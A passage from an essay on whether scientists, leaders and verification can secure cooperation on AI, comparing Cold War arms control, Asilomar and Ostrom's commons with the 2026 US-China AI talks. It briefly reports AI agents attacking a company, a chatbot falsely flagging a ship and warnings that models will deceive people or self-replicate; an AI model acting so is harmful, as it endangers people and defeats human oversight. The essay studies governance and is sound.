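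| Kind of state | Scientists reach those who decide | The decision survives opposition | Policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, leader distrusts outside contacts | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Closed, leader wants new advice | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Open | 90% | 15% | 14% |

These figures suggest that an open state usually responds a little to experts, while a closed one hardly responds until the right person takes power. The history of nuclear testing fits this pattern. Evgenii Velikhov, a physicist who knew many American colleagues, advised Mikhail Gorbachev, who stopped Soviet tests in the summer of 1985. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, says the moratorium was at least partly the work of individuals and groups with ties like Velikhov's, and did not come from the defence and foreign ministries. The next year Velikhov and the Natural Resources Defense Council,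 a private American environmental group, arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. In 1963, diplomats had failed to agree on monitoring on Soviet soil.

American policy hardly changed. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests, but it backed down in October to avoid weakening President Reagan before a summit. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. Congress did not impose a moratorium on American tests until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The scientists gained more by persuading the leader of a closed state than by persuading one chamber of an open legislature.

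Scientists could also explain each side's politics to the other. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told Soviet experts that they had misunderstood Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. The Soviet Union was refusing to cut its missiles until the United States gave up the plan. Stone advised cutting missiles first, arguing that Congress would lose interest in the defences once there were fewer missiles to stop. A Soviet negotiator would have had good reason to distrust the same advice from an American official.

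### When scientists act before governments do

Scientists who control the knowledge or the experiments themselves can withhold that knowledge or refrain from those experiments without first persuading a state, and hope that governments follow.

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked other physicists to keep certain results on nuclear fission to themselves. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that if splitting a uranium atom released spare neutrons, a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be very dangerous in the hands of certain governments. Colleagues in the United States and Britain were ready to agree to his request, but Joliot-Curie's group published in March and again in April. Joliot-Curie replied that the request was reasonable but came too late, since American newspapers had already reported related work. Within days of the April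 paper, physicists in Germany wrote to two ministries about the possible uses of uranium.

Szilard's plan required everyone who could make the measurement to stay silent. If there had been ten such laboratories, each with an independent 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all ten would was only about 35%. Joliot-Curie had no sympathy for Hitler and no particular quarrel with Szilard, but he doubted that the others would stay silent. If he kept quiet and one of them published, he would lose the credit for a great discovery.

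Secrecy worked better from the summer of 1940, when a committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit began to screen papers for American journals. By then the war had divided physicists, and those who withheld results were helping their own side. One result they withheld showed that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and turned to scarce heavy water, though historians dispute how much that delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

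Biologists had an easier problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Laboratories generally complied. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they estimated to be riskier. For those, they recommended sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

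In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it paid for. A university that broke them could lose its grants. Scientists were able to influence the government very directly in this case because the NIH employed many biologists, Berg's letter had asked it to act, and it could do so without a new law. The agency relaxed the rules within a few years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

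The biologists at Asilomar gave up little, though the meeting is often held up as a model for AI. They delayed some experiments by months, no company yet had a product to protect, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Szilard had asked physicists to keep quiet about a possible weapon on the eve of a war. He and Berg both relied on colleagues who respected them, so the difference in outcome has more to do with what people had to give up by holding back.

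In December 2024, 38 scientists from several countries followed Berg's example and warned about "mirror bacteria" in the journal *Science*. The molecules of life are handed, like gloves. Proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses a right-handed sugar, and a mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, the scientists wrote, and the viruses and other microbes that keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread among people, animals and plants. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least a decade, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Several of them had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, which made the warning more believable.

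The first official responses were advisory. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror-image organisms, but its recommendations do not bind governments. The Asilomar precedent suggests that public funders could quickly do more by writing the limit into the terms of their grants. States have little reason to resist, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without building a whole organism. A country that holds back therefore loses almost nothing, while one that went ahead would endanger its own people. The limit would be harder to maintain if a military laboratory saw a use for such an organism.

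### Doomed to cooperate

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons scientists sometimes went unpaid, and the guards and closed borders that had protected its plutonium and enriched uranium were failing. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, visited Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories in February 1992. His book *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016) collects the participants' accounts of what followed.

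Russian and American scientists began with joint physics experiments. The Russians had done excellent work on very strong magnetic fields, and the experiments let them meet the Americans as equals instead of as a security problem. The two sides already knew one another because teams from both countries had measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. Their governments had agreed that nuclear material must be protected from theft but were struggling to agree on who could enter which building. In 1994 the laboratories began their own programme, in which Russian specialists designed fences, detectors and inventories for their sites with American money and advice, often without admitting Americans to the most secret areas.

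This is perhaps the clearest case of personal ties improving security, because the people who trusted one another also looked after the material. But they still needed their governments' permission to work together. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, relations between the governments broke down and Russia ended most of the joint security work, even though many of the scientists had been colleagues for two decades and wanted to continue.

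### Chinese and Western AI scientists

The nearest equivalent to Pugwash for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started it in October 2023, and it has met five times, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Participants at the 2024 Beijing meeting proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

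The latest statement, from April 2026, addresses a different danger. It warns that criminals, terrorists and lone individuals with few resources will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that help with biological weapons will follow soon after. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), gives the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate. It asks governments and developers to set capability thresholds that trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to put them in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It also asks the leading countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks and require screening of synthetic DNA orders.

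The choice of danger is shrewd because neither government wants terrorists to shut down its power grid, just as neither superpower wanted other countries to have nuclear weapons when they supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The statement mentions loss of control over AI only as a further risk. Limiting that risk would mean restraining the strongest systems in both countries, the systems over which their interests conflict most.

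Some of the scientists are close to official bodies. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Yao is among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, and has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Xi Jinping answered a letter from Yao in 2024, but the exchange was about training young scientists, not safety. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 countries backed its 2026 edition (Fattahi, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In Haas's terms, these scientists have reached the stage of holding posts, but this does not show that they have changed policy, since a government may appoint a famous critic to look responsible.

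In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026) discuss another channel, an unofficial American-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security that has gone on for seven years. Chinese and European experts held four such meetings in 2024 and 2025, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments proposed to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Scientists may have influenced this proposal, which resembles the sharing they had asked for in April. But both governments also had their own reason to want warnings, because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes former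 American officials defending the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Showing that the scientists made a difference would require evidence like the Soviet letters of 1960, such as a draft, briefing or memoir in which an official took the idea from them.

### Would the states have agreed anyway?

In almost every success so far, the governments concerned had their own reasons to agree. Evangelista lists several for the Cold War. The two sides had reached rough parity, so neither had to accept inferiority. The arms race was expensive, above all for the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev told his public that "missiles are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them". People there also remembered the Second World War. Quarrels over Vietnam, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan held back cooperation even when the scientists got on well.

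Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that economic decline gave Soviet leaders good reason to retreat at the end of the Cold War, regardless of who had been talking to them. They complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, including Evangelista's, but only a few basic accounts of the economic pressures. Their argument is persuasive about the cuts to the army, but it explains less well why Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests unilaterally, which saved little money, or let foreigners put seismometers beside the test site.

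Scholars can partly separate the two explanations. Haas proposes comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Evangelista's larger study, *Unarmed Forces*, compares issues on which transnational networks were present with issues on which they were absent, and includes cases where Soviet policy did not become more moderate. According to the publisher's summary, it concludes that these networks were at times crucial because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. This is a modest claim, and it is hard to make a stronger one from so few cases.

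Scientists may matter a great deal even if states listen to them only when the states' interests already agree. Suppose there is a 30% chance that two rivals' interests will allow a treaty in some decade, and no chance of a treaty otherwise. If nobody has worked out what the treaty should say or how to monitor it, the rivals reach a treaty in 20% of the cases where their interests allow it, so the overall chance is 6%. If scientists have done that work beforehand, the rivals reach a treaty in 50% of those cases, and the overall chance rises to 15%. In this example, the scientists' network makes a treaty two and a half times as likely without changing either state's interests.

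Scientists can do more when a government is unsure of its interests, as Soviet leaders were about missile defence. Governments are at least as unsure about advanced AI, and in the race models described earlier, whether they race or pause often depends on how great they think the danger is.

The Cold War comparison is least reassuring about China's position. Evangelista asks whether the Chinese government would favour nuclear restraint without the parity that the Soviet Union had, and whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to their government that Soviet scientists had. He also notes that contacts between Chinese and American scientists are far more common than Soviet-American ones were, and so less special. Velikhov was one of a handful of people who could tell a Soviet leader what American physicists really thought, whereas a Chinese leader can ask many people and choose the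 answer he prefers.

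## Does trust between leaders bind their states?

A leader who doesn't know which adviser to believe can judge the other leader in person. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met five times between 1985 and 1988, and in that period signed the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Political scientists disagree about how much such meetings can achieve.

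### The case for meeting face to face

Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that leaders often cannot read a rival's peaceful gestures correctly until they trust the person who makes them. An offer to disarm may be sincere, or it may be meant to make the other side relax. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, American officials dismissed the move as propaganda. Wheeler thinks meetings can solve this problem if the two leaders bond. To bond, each has to see that they share some interests and that the other is a person with fears of his own. Each then stops asking at every step what would happen if the other cheated.

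Marcus Holmes argues in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) that meeting in person helps leaders judge each other's intentions. He cites neuroscience research suggesting that when we watch people speak, our brains partly simulate their expressions and movements, which gives us some sense of what they intend. Leaders cannot get those cues from each other through letters or ambassadors.

Both writers use Reagan and Gorbachev as their main example. In Geneva in November 1985, the two leaders talked alone with their interpreters, and afterwards declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In Reykjavik the next October, they discussed giving up nuclear weapons altogether, but the talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted Reagan to confine research on space-based missile defence to the laboratory for ten years. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces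 (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, but in Moscow in 1988 he told a reporter that he had been talking about another era.

Leaders can also misjudge each other badly in person. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed experiments on lie detection and found that people told lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Participants mostly judged strangers from short statements. Leaders who spend days together may do better, but the people they are judging are unusually practised at seeming sincere.

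Leaders do not always have to bond to reach a deal. Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat got on so badly at Camp David in 1978 that President Carter kept them apart for most of the talks. Those talks led to a peace between Israel and Egypt that has lasted ever since.

### What a concession can prove

Andrew Kydd thinks that states need some form of trust to cooperate, and that they build it mainly through what they give up. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) he distinguishes trustworthy states, which would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, from untrustworthy ones, which would rather exploit it. Both kinds say they want peace, so a signal reassures a rival only if sending it means giving up more than an untrustworthy state would be willing to.

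The payoffs of the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma show why a state can't prove it is trustworthy just by making a sacrifice. Two states that distrust each other both defect and get 2 each. If a trustworthy state wins its rival's trust, both cooperate and it gets 4. If an untrustworthy state wins its rival's trust, it exploits the rival and also gets 4. Winning trust therefore raises either state's payoff by 2. Both will make a gesture that requires giving up 1, and neither will make one that requires giving up 3, so the rival can't tell them apart in either case.

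A gesture is informative when an untrustworthy state would lose more by making it than a trustworthy one would. Suppose a government pulls its tanks back from a border. A government that never meant to attack loses some protection, say 1 unit, while one that did mean to attack loses the means to do so, say 3 units. If withdrawing would gain either government 2 units, only the peaceful one would do it.

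Gorbachev made a series of concessions that would have cost an aggressive Soviet leadership more and more.

| Soviet concession | What an aggressive leadership would have lost | Western response |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests, 1985 | Little, because it could resume them | Officials in Washington dismissed it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles aimed at Western Europe, though longer-range ones could hit the same cities | The US Senate approved the treaty, but many officials stayed wary |
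| Cut of 500,000 troops, including large tank forces in Europe, announced in 1988 | Much of its ability to launch a surprise attack | More Western leaders came round, but the next president wanted to wait |
| No use of force as communist governments fell in 1989 | Its control of Eastern Europe | Western leaders largely stopped treating the Soviet Union as an enemy |

With the assurance-game payoffs, a state should cooperate once it is more than 67% sure that its rival is trustworthy. A Western leader who began at 30% would have needed evidence nearly five times as likely to come from a trustworthy Soviet leadership as from an untrustworthy one. Three independent concessions, each 1.7 times as likely to come from a trustworthy leadership, would together have been enough.

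Kydd's account explains the timing of the INF Treaty better than Wheeler's does. Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree when they met at Reykjavik. Gorbachev removed the main obstacle the following February, while the two were thousands of miles apart, by dropping his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit missile defence. He then accepted the abolition of the missiles on both sides, which Reagan had proposed in 1981 and earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

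Wheeler can reply that somebody still had to interpret the concessions. Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, had the same intelligence reports and had met Gorbachev, but on taking office in January 1989 he ordered a review of policy toward the Soviet Union that held up negotiations for months. His national security adviser said on television that the Cold War was not over. The concessions that had persuaded Reagan left Bush unconvinced, and events in Eastern Europe did more to persuade him. The difference between the two presidents suggests that Reagan's personal experience of Gorbachev made some difference, but also that one president's trust doesn't pass to the next.

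Kydd's theory also requires the rival to know how much a state gives up by making a concession. If the Soviet economy could no longer support such a large army, as Brooks and Wohlforth argue, Gorbachev gave up less by cutting it than he appeared to. A Western observer could then have read the cut as a sign of weakness and expected the Soviet Union to reverse it once it was stronger.

### The people at home who can say no

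A leader who trusts the other side may still be unable to get a deal approved at home. Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), describes international negotiation as a two-level game. The negotiators look for terms that both can accept, and each must also satisfy the people at home who can block the result, such as legislators, generals or a party leadership. Putnam calls the deals those people would approve a side's "win-set", and agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

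The dispute over inspections that delayed the test ban illustrates this. Khrushchev had to satisfy his colleagues and Kennedy had to satisfy a suspicious Senate, and no number of inspections was acceptable to both. A treaty that left out underground tests was, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Putnam distinguishes a leader who deliberately breaks a deal from one who cannot get it approved, and calls the second case involuntary defection. Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles, in June 1979 and embraced at the ceremony. Six months later, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one. Both governments still largely kept to the treaty's limits until 1986 because the limits suited them.

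The INF Treaty could pass because both win-sets were unusually wide. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block one. Some conservatives compared Reagan to Chamberlain, but few senators could believe he was soft on communism, and they approved the treaty by 93 to 5. Gorbachev had to overcome his generals, who resented giving up a new missile that they said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, which let Gorbachev dismiss his defence minister and weaken the military's resistance.

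Leaders who get on well can help each other politically at home, for example by buying the other country's exports or giving the other leader a public success to show voters. But a leader may also win a better bargain by saying that his legislature would reject further concessions. The other side then has to judge whether this is true, and personal trust may help.

*Trusting Enemies* includes an example of this difficulty with personal trust. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, and the two signed a declaration of peace. Pakistani troops were already moving into positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and by May the countries were fighting. Historians dispute how much the army had told Sharif, so Vajpayee may have judged Sharif correctly but misjudged what Pakistan would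 do.

### The treaty after Reagan and Gorbachev

Reagan left office less than eight months after the INF Treaty took effect in June 1988, and Gorbachev fell from power in December 1991. The treaty lasted until August 2019, so for more than 27 of its 31 years neither man was in power. Their friendship may have helped create the treaty, but it cannot explain why the treaty lasted. By 1991 both sides had destroyed the missiles it banned, and for years neither government saw much reason to build new ones.

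Then their interests changed. Russian leaders complained that countries near their borders could build such missiles and Russia could not. American commanders had a similar complaint about China, which had never signed the treaty and had built a large force of missiles within the banned ranges. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by testing a new cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the Americans of breaking the treaty too. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not visit sites to settle the dispute.

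Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. Gorbachev, then 87, protested in the American press. Of the two leaders whose relationship had helped produce the treaty, only he was still alive, and he no longer held any office. The treaty ended the following summer. As a commitment between governments, it had remained in force for about three decades after both leaders left office, but it ended when later leaders no longer wanted it.

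### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

Official American-Chinese talks on AI began in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that this meeting made no meaningful progress. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would try talks again.

Officials did much of the work before the leaders next met. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes eight hours of talks in New York on 20 September between China's He Lifeng and two American officials, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The talks were mainly about trade, but according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry said they included the two countries'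 first dialogue on AI under that arrangement.

Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists two results on AI: a dialogue about its risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Neither side accepted a limit on what it may build. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

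So the channel did not originate in rapport between Trump and Xi, though officials may have pursued it because both leaders wanted the visit to go well. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that personal diplomacy between the leaders is important. But he saw the emphasis on contact between officials and between armed forces as an effort to make the stability more durable.

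### Did the November dialogue happen?

There is no public sign that the dialogue held a separate session in November. On the 17th, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no date for it apart from the leaders' summit in Shenzhen on the 18th and 19th. On the 24th, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for November and mentioned no session.

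The officials may have met privately. They may also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as a dialogue, since the Chinese ministry had already counted part of a round of trade talks as the first one. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

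The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without describing them. The phrase may refer to the military agreement.

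That agreement extends one from November 2024, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Biden have very different relations with Xi, so the similarity suggests that this kind of promise appeals to both governments whoever leads them, because neither wants a machine to start a war.

### Who would answer, and what would they report?

The incident channel is less developed than the announcement suggests. According to EconoTimes, the governments haven't said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they must report, or what either should do after an alert. Bessent leads the American side, but Huxiu writes that China has not clearly named anyone to lead its side.

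The Treasury secretary's role is a change from the earlier AI talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of those talks, with officials who specialised in AI safety. China treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, and the two governments have moved closer to that approach by attaching the new dialogue to trade negotiations. Unlike a technical specialist, a Treasury secretary can speak for the president and offer concessions on other subjects. But a tariff dispute could now delay talks about dangerous models.

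Deciding what should trigger an alert is the harder problem. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagree about who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and China does not want one country to define the threshold for both. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, a person close to the Chinese negotiating team says the governments left specific questions for November because time was short. The commentary lists some of them: what counts as a major risk, how quickly a government must report one, what information it must share, and what happens if it stays silent.

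American and Chinese officials could disagree about whether China needed to be told of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. An official in Washington could call it a domestic matter because both companies are American. An official in Beijing could reply that China needed to know at once because the next swarm of agents might also attack targets outside the United States. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

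A working channel would not require much trust, because neither country gains from a war started by mistake. Huxiu retells a CNN story that an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped them. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he did not know of the matter. If CNN's account is accurate, a call to someone in Beijing might have helped.

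### What did the promises cost?

In the table, we apply Kydd's test to each step Trump and Xi took by considering a government that intends to race ahead whatever it tells its rival.

| Step | What it would cost that government | Did the leaders agree to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI | Nothing | Yes, according to the White House |
| Discussing risks and testing methods | Some officials' time, though it may learn something in return | Yes |
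| A channel for reporting incidents, with no agreed trigger | Little, because it can decide that nothing needs reporting | Yes |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Little, as long as nobody can check | Yes, according to Bessent |
| A limit on training that the other side can inspect | Its chance of winning the race | No |

The meetings between Trump and Xi give each side little evidence about the other's intentions on AI, because an untrustworthy government would have agreed to everything these two governments agreed to. The meetings were nonetheless very warm. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug at the foot of the aircraft stairs, where Xi had come to greet a foreign leader for the first time since taking power in 2012.

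Neither leader made himself much more vulnerable to the other's choices. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Around the same time, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

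The two governments have given up more on other subjects. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how the United States eased some of its controls on chips while China suspended controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. Either government could take back its concession, and the new American chip rules show how quickly that can happen, so these concessions are weaker evidence than the destruction of missiles.

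George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng in Shenzhen, defends starting with easier subjects such as farm trade, because early results can build trust. Small steps may prepare for major concessions in this way. The INF Treaty followed two years of meetings and many smaller gestures, but someone eventually made a major concession, which nobody has yet done on AI.

### How long would it last?

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Taken literally, that assurance covers about 26 months, until Trump's term ends in January 2029. An agreement meant to control superintelligence would have to last much longer.

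Trump also faces constraints at home. His party had lost seats in the midterm elections earlier that month, and a treaty limiting AI would need 67 votes in a full Senate. He can make an agreement on his own authority, but his successor could cancel it just as easily. Chen points out that a farm deal would help Trump in agricultural states, which is the kind of help Putnam expects one leader to give another. But larger soya bean orders would not make senators less afraid of losing an AI race, even if they made voters friendlier towards China.

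Xi faces no election, and outsiders can see much less of the opposition he might meet. That makes it harder for American negotiators to judge which agreements he could get accepted at home. A Chinese negotiator who says the army would never accept inspectors may be describing a real obstacle or making one up.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's view of AI risk changed considerably during the autumn. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay and the endorsements that followed, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). At the summit later that month he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

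On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told other leaders that although AI's "bad elements" need careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). At the same gathering, Xi instead urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

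Over two months, Trump went from denying the danger to admitting that it needs managing. He was more consistent in refusing any rule that might make the United States lose its lead. In the race models described earlier, a government races if it fears a rival's victory more than losing control of AI. Trump's statements fit that description even after he began to take the risk more seriously.

His administration has responded similarly to the calls for pacing. It obtained a voluntary pledge from the largest companies, resisted their request for an antitrust exemption and told three of them to agree on standards among themselves. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue with China carries no commitment to slow AI development. Abiri argues in Caixin that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should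 next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### Did the chief executives' appeal reach the summit?

The American chief executives had access at the right time to influence the September agreement. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) says their remarks helped create the conditions for it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and the next evening Altman and Musk attended the state dinner for Xi at the White House. That week OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing national security concerns about AI, similar to what the two countries announced. Trump moved from "hoax" to a task force in only 20 days.

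The order of events counts against a large effect. Trump and Xi had agreed on the dialogue in May, almost four months before Amodei's essay. Officials had already held their long meeting in New York by the week OpenAI called for secure channels. Trump's first known response to the appeal was to call the fear behind it a hoax. The dinner guests also included Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who opposed what the others were asking for.

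The governments had other reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, CNN published its story about the cargo ship two days before the talks in New York, and an election was approaching. Huxiu suggests that the ship explains the channel, but its only evidence is that the dates are close together. The claim that the chief executives explain it has the same weakness.

The content of the agreement is more informative than its timing. Amodei wanted the two countries to work towards common testing and perhaps a speed limit. They agreed to talk about testing and to send each other warnings, which both governments could want without believing that AI development should slow down. If the appeal had changed Trump's view of the national interest, he would probably have accepted some constraint, or at least asked Xi whether China would accept one too.

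The executives may even have made a constraint harder to accept. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security. Officials could reasonably conclude from this warning that they should tighten chip limits before negotiating about anything else. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because each has also said how much it values AI for global competition.

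The chief executives probably made AI more prominent at the summit, and may have hurried the officials along, without much changing what the two states were willing to do. American drafts from before 12 September would be a good test of this. If they contain the incident channel, the appeal did not produce it. If the channel appears only in later drafts, in wording that resembles OpenAI's, the chief executives deserve more credit than the dates suggest.

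## What can rules and verification do where trust runs out?

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that promise will work. For now, each has only the other's word for it. Verification means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it does what it promised. This can make up for a good deal of missing trust.

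The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how much inspection can help. Each party got 3 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator got 1. Suppose inspectors catch a lone defector in time with probability *d*, and the other party then defects too, so that both get 2. A lone defector now gets 4 − 2*d* on average, and a lone cooperator gets 1 + *d*. If *p* is the probability that the other party cooperates, cooperating is the better choice when *p* is above (1 − *d*)/*d*.

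| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed before cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% |

Two governments that each expect the other to cheat can still do better by cooperating if inspection is good enough. But even thorough inspection fails if it finds a secret AI project only after the project has succeeded.

### Rules that the users enforce

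The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations without a private owner or a government in charge. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more, and kept half of the fine. On some Spanish canals, farmers took water in turn, so the next farmer in line was there to see whether the one before took too much. These people knew one another well, but they also had rules that made cheating easy to see and gave somebody a reason to stop it.

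In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom drew eight design principles from the arrangements that lasted. The table adds a rough judgement of how well each would work if the shared resource were the world's safety from dangerous AI.

| Ostrom's principle | Would it work for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource, and on what it includes | Partly, since few can train frontier models now, but falling costs will let in more |
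| Rules that suit local conditions and share burdens fairly | Hard to maintain when conditions change within months |
| Users help to make the rules | Easy for a few companies and states, but most people at risk are not among them |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Only if rivals let monitors into secret sites |
| Penalties that start small and grow | For late reports, but not for a disaster that allows no second offence |
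| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Possible, though America and China have yet to agree on what counts as an incident |
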